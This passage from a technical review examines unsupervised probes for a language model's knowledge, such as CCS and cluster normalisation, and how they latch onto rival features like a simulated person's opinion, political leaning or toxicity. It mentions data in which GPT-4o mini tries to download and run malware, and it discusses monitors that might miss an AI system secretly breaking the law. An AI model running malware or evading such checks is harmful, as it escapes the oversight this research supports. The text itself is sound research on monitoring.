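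The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and added at random either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative." It then asked for the reader's own view. In Chinchilla, the unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment, and the CCS runs no longer split into two groups. This held at every layer the team checked. A single mention of Alice's opinion produced the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but in T5-FLAN-XXL it took several, such as "She says it's clearly positive."

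Farquhar and colleagues warn that this may be something much simpler than the human simulator from the SmartVault example, which it resembles. In each text, Alice's remark and the answer each contain the word "positive" or "negative". A feature that records only whether the two words match would give the same results as one that tracks what Alice believes. According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so a reader would also expect the matching word next. The experiment therefore shows that these searches can miss the sentiment, but it doesn't show that they find a simulated person's beliefs.

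### An opinion that the text only implies

The third experiment removed the matching words. The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt began with three worked examples, all of which Alice answered correctly in the ordinary version. In the modified version, she was an anti-capitalist who gave the wrong answer whenever the right one was "company". The experiment tested whether a search would give the correct topic or Alice's answer on a new text about a company.

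In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's answer on texts about companies and the correct answer on other texts. The principal component and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate throughout, and T5-11B seems to have learned only whether a text was about a company.

The wording of the prompt makes the Chinchilla result hard to interpret. Every text ended with a sentence such as "Alice says 'Choice 1'." If Alice avoids the correct answer, this sentence is true when it names the wrong topic. A probe could therefore have tracked Alice's answers because it detected whether sentences are true.

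Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce the result with three smaller models. In Mistral-7B, most CCS runs were highly accurate on texts about companies, and none followed Alice. The top principal component was 100% accurate on the same texts. When the team prompted Mistral for its own answers, its accuracy on these texts was 96% with the ordinary prompt but 39% with the modified one. With the modified prompt, the model's output mostly imitated Alice, but an unlabelled search still recovered the topic, as Burns had hoped such a search could.

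Laurito and colleagues think the difference is most likely due to size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters and may represent Alice's bias more clearly. If so, the problem would be worse in larger models. But the two models differ in other ways, and these studies did not repeat the test on different sizes of the same model.

### Ordinary changes to the prompt

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts that a researcher might plausibly choose, without planting a feature. Each prompt asked Chinchilla whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true. The first asked the question plainly. The second began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. The third gave the same instructions but attributed them and the answers to a "Professor Smith". The unlabelled methods, especially the principal component and k-means, were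 more accurate with the two longer prompts. The differences were less systematic in the other two models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

The team argues that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such instructions, and that there is no principled way to choose the best prompt. Researchers can use labels to identify the best prompt afterwards, but they don't have labels in the cases where they would most want to use these methods.

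When Laurito and colleagues repeated this experiment on TruthfulQA, the results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. They considered many of its questions ambiguous and preferred CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. These are Mistral's accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
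| Top principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The labelled probe was equally accurate with all three prompts, which suggests that the activations separated true from false equally well each time. The longer prompts probably made that separation more salient, so the searches found it more easily. Laurito and colleagues instead suggest that the prompt changes the quality of the model's knowledge, since a model may simulate a more careful speaker, but this fits the probe's constant accuracy less well.

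In the fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues counted how often CCS and the principal component gave the same answer. If two methods have accuracies a and b and make their errors independently, they should agree on a share

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the questions. For accuracies of 90% and 80%, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. The observed agreement was higher than this in every case. The team takes this as a sign that the consistency condition contributes little. However, any two methods will tend to fail together on questions that the model finds hard, so some extra agreement would appear even if they worked quite differently. The principal component also favours answers with opposite values indirectly, as EleutherAI pointed out, so the two methods are less different than they seem.

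### Removing a rival by clustering

Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other should cancel "Banana", because the word appears in both texts, yet a search can still find it. Laurito and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model also represents combinations of features, for which Samuel Marks had reported some evidence in 2024. One such combination distinguishes texts that have "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed" from texts with the other two pairings.

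Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Another entry is 3 for "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed", and −3 for the other two combinations. The table shows the activation after "positive" minus the activation after "negative":

| Review | Added word | Truth entry | Combination entry | Combination entry after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 2 | 6 | 0 |
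| Negative | Banana | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| Positive | Shed | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Negative | Shed | −2 | −6 | 0 |

Subtracting one average from all "positive" endings and another from all "negative" ones, as is usual, leaves the combination entry unchanged, because its values of 3 and −3 average to zero across the two words. The entry's variance is 36, compared with 4 for truth, so the top principal component separates "Banana" from "Shed". The entry also takes opposite values within each pair, so it satisfies negation consistency as well as truth does.

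The repair, called cluster normalisation, has three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters with similar averages. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups of points and doesn't need to know in advance how many there are.
3. Within each cluster, rescale the "positive" and "negative" activations separately so that each group has an average of zero and a variance of one. Then run the search as before.

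In the example, truth and the combination entry both cancel in the pair averages, but the word does not, so the clusters are "Banana" and "Shed". Every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster has a combination entry of 3, so subtracting the average leaves 0. The truth entry is 1 for half of those texts and −1 for the rest, so its average is 0 and subtracting that average leaves the entry unchanged.

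Laurito and colleagues tested this on film reviews with 50 runs per method. At test time, they normalised over the whole dataset instead of within clusters, so the direction had to work with the distraction still present. These are the average accuracies on sentiment for Mistral-7B, in percent:

| Planted feature | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 |
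| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 |

The labelled probe reached 94% with random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so the repair closed much of the gap to the labelled probe in three of the four comparisons and almost none in the fourth. Results for five other models were broadly similar, though gains were smaller with Alice's opinion than with random words. Phi-2 did worse with the repair in the Alice condition. Even without the repair, few of the Mistral probes tracked Alice's opinion. In other models, her opinion often interfered with the searches, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

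The normalisation does not remove every rival feature. A model might represent a combination of truth and the added word, with one value for true answers with "Banana" and false answers with "Shed", and another for the other two combinations. Within a cluster whose texts all have the same word, this feature varies exactly as truth does, so the normalisation leaves it in place. A search that relied on it alone would classify every "Banana" text correctly and every "Shed" text incorrectly, or the reverse.

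A more important case is an entry that records whether an answer agrees with what a person would say. One answer in each pair agrees and the other does not, so the entry cancels in the pair average, just as truth does. The clusters therefore will not separate questions by the person's opinion, and the feature will survive, as will any other truth-like feature stored in the same way. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a model's knowledge from that of a simulated speaker. The method also had little effect on the differences between prompts, where it changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

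The procedure could also remove the truth entry. A model that has just read a film review probably represents its sentiment before it reaches the answer. If the pair averages contained sentiment strongly enough, the clusters might separate positive reviews from negative ones. Every "positive" answer in the positive cluster would then be correct, so subtracting the average would erase the truth entry. Laurito and colleagues say that the pair averages don't seem to contain such information in practice, but that this needs more study.

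### Rivals in mathematics, politics and online comments

Canavan and colleagues (February 2026) tested more methods on more realistic data. They assumed that researchers have unlabelled examples of the task they care about, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a pretrained model. The easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. Most comparisons used Llama 3.1 8B.

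| Method | Labels it uses |
|---|---|
| Prompt without examples, or with randomly labelled ones | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | None |
| CCS and top principal component | None, except to choose the sign |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy task |
| CCS loss plus loss on easy labels | Easy task |
| Ensembles of many directions | None, or easy task |
| Labelled probe and labelled prompt | The task itself, as ceilings |

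In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels the examples, those labels go into new prompts, and the process repeats. The researchers used it instead of internal coherence maximization, a related method, because it takes less compute and earlier work had found its labels to be about as accurate. They chose the layer for all the probes by finding where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems, which requires labels and should, if anything, help CCS.

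For the planted rivals, they took school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge whether the first solution was more correct than the second. They then marked one of the two solutions, chosen at random, in one of three ways:

- A sentence in the prompt reported that a professor had given that solution's answer.
- The solution had unusual punctuation, such as exclamation marks in place of full stops.
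- The solution was in the past or future tense.

Adding the professor lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the unusual punctuation, and within 2 points with the change of tense. The team suggests that agreement with the professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the rival feature, and many possible rivals have little effect.

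Unlike the other two rivals, a professor's opinion is normally evidence. Canavan and colleagues made the professor's answers no better than chance, but a model cannot tell this from a single prompt. A model that found a problem difficult might reasonably come to believe the professor's answer, and a probe that followed the professor would then be reading the model's belief correctly. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably help against this rival. This may be because the professor gave a different number for each problem, so the pair averages might not form two clear groups as they would for "Banana" and "Shed".

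The remaining rival features were already in the data. CCS and the top principal component followed political leaning instead of accuracy on claims from LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. All the other methods that used no labels for this task made the same error, except the ensembles of principal components.

An 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether many of these political claims are accurate, which would limit any method's agreement with the accuracy labels. But missing knowledge alone would lead to guesses, not to answers that follow political leaning.

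On the news-site comments, which come from a dataset called Civil Comments, the searches tended to find toxicity instead of sexual content. Both properties are easier to judge from the text than a disputed political fact, yet only bootstrapped prompting clearly followed sexual explicitness when the prompt asked about it. The model could probably detect sexual explicitness here, but the searches returned toxicity, which was more prominent.

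### Unbalanced sets and questions without an answer

Canavan and colleagues tested the unlabelled methods on sequences of ten computer commands by GPT-4o mini, which either did its assigned task or tried to download and run malware. The methods did poorly after training on sets in which almost every example was safe.

The lack of balance was not the only cause. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a post by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues about the work, reports that the unlabelled methods already did poorly when half the sequences were safe, partly because of salient features that nobody had planted, such as the length of the answer. The data do contain an artificial feature, however, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A classifier could therefore gain some accuracy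 by recognising that model's style.

The researchers mention that one could try to rebalance the training set using rough labels, obtained for example by prompting the model. They expect that the other problems could undermine this approach, since the rough labels might also follow a rival feature.

The test that mixed mathematics solutions with claims about what government ought to do used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The team computed the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which they call relative confidence, as

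½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G is the set of scores for mathematics, P is the set for politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. Suppose half of the mathematics scores are 2 and half are −2:

| Scores for the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 2, half −2 | 50% |
| All 6 | 18% |

Several methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but their relative confidence stayed below 60%, for different reasons. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct, which resembles the second row. CCS separated mathematics from politics, as in the third row, which reflects another rival feature, the subject of the text, more than overconfidence about politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic and that the large difference between the two kinds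 of text encouraged the error.

### Finding candidates first and choosing afterwards

Burns expected that researchers could list a model's few truth-like features and then choose the right one. The two improvements that Canavan and colleagues tested are partial versions of this plan. The first combines many unlabelled predictors in the hope that some track the truth. The second adds labels from an easy task, which can exclude features unrelated to truth.

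The candidates were 128 or 256 random directions or principal components. One way to combine them without labels is to go through them in turn, reverse any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and add each one to the sum. This favours whatever many candidates have in common. If most of them partly track political leaning and only one tracks accuracy, that one has little influence.

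The other way weights each candidate by its AUROC on the easy labelled task:

weight ∝ exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1]

Suppose one of 128 candidates has an AUROC of 0.95 and the others are at chance. It gets exp(4.5), or about 90, times the weight of each other candidate, but only 41% of the total weight because there are 127 others. Candidates along which activations vary widely also contribute more to the sum than others with the same weight. The team tried scaling all candidates to the same variance, but this reduced performance on the problems with the professor.

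Ensembles of principal components avoided tracking political leaning in LIAR. This is encouraging for Burns's plan because it suggests that the candidates contained usable information about accuracy, even though the most salient one tracked something else. The same ensembles did not avoid tracking toxicity in Civil Comments. In the mixture of mathematics and politics, the version weighted by easy labels ranked the mathematics solutions worse than other methods did. Training a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together was also unreliable.

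These failures are only moderate evidence against the plan. Burns wanted to choose one candidate, whereas an ensemble averages many. His candidates were also supposed to be features that the model consistently represents and that pass a test for negation. A random direction doesn't have to meet either condition, and a principal component only has to account for much of the variation.

Even a successful result would not have settled the hardest choice, which is between the model's own belief and human opinion. Statements about which number is larger can rule out leaning, toxicity and length, because none of these predicts whether such a statement is true. But an ordinary person also compares numbers correctly, so a feature for human opinion would score as well on these easy labels as the model's own belief, and the weighting would keep both.

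### Whether the planted features are too artificial

Unlabelled search can be defended on the ground that real data do not contain planted words like "Banana" and "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a drastic feature is unlikely to occur, and expect methods with stricter consistency conditions to avoid it. Several results support this defence. An instruction-trained model followed Alice's opinion only after she had repeated it, her implied opinion did not affect smaller models, and changes of tense and punctuation made little difference. Unlabelled methods had also done well on many ordinary datasets before anyone planted a rival feature.

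The results on LIAR and Civil Comments weaken this defence considerably, because both rival features were already in the data and the prompts stated plainly which property the researchers wanted. Schouten and Bloem had seen the same problem on a smaller scale when their search found sentiment instead of plausible causes. The results on ordinary datasets also don't prove that a search will usually find truth rather than a rival feature. Researchers picked those datasets for their clear correct answers, so they have fewer prominent features that compete with correctness than a collection of political statements or computer commands would.

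Burns worried most about rival features that represent a simulated believer's view of what is true. Political leaning, toxicity and length are not views of that kind, so additional labels or a test for logical consistency might exclude them. The experiments with Alice and the professor come closest to planting a simulated believer, but their results have simpler explanations. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would use common misconceptions that a model can be shown to reject and compare a search's answers with both the model's view and the popular one.

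Canavan and colleagues could recognise each failure because they had labels for both the rival and the property they wanted. Someone using the same search to check whether an AI system was breaking the law in ways people can't notice would have neither set of labels, so they might not discover that the search had found the wrong feature until the mistake caused serious harm. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on data that contain known rivals, even when the methods already do well on standard benchmarks.
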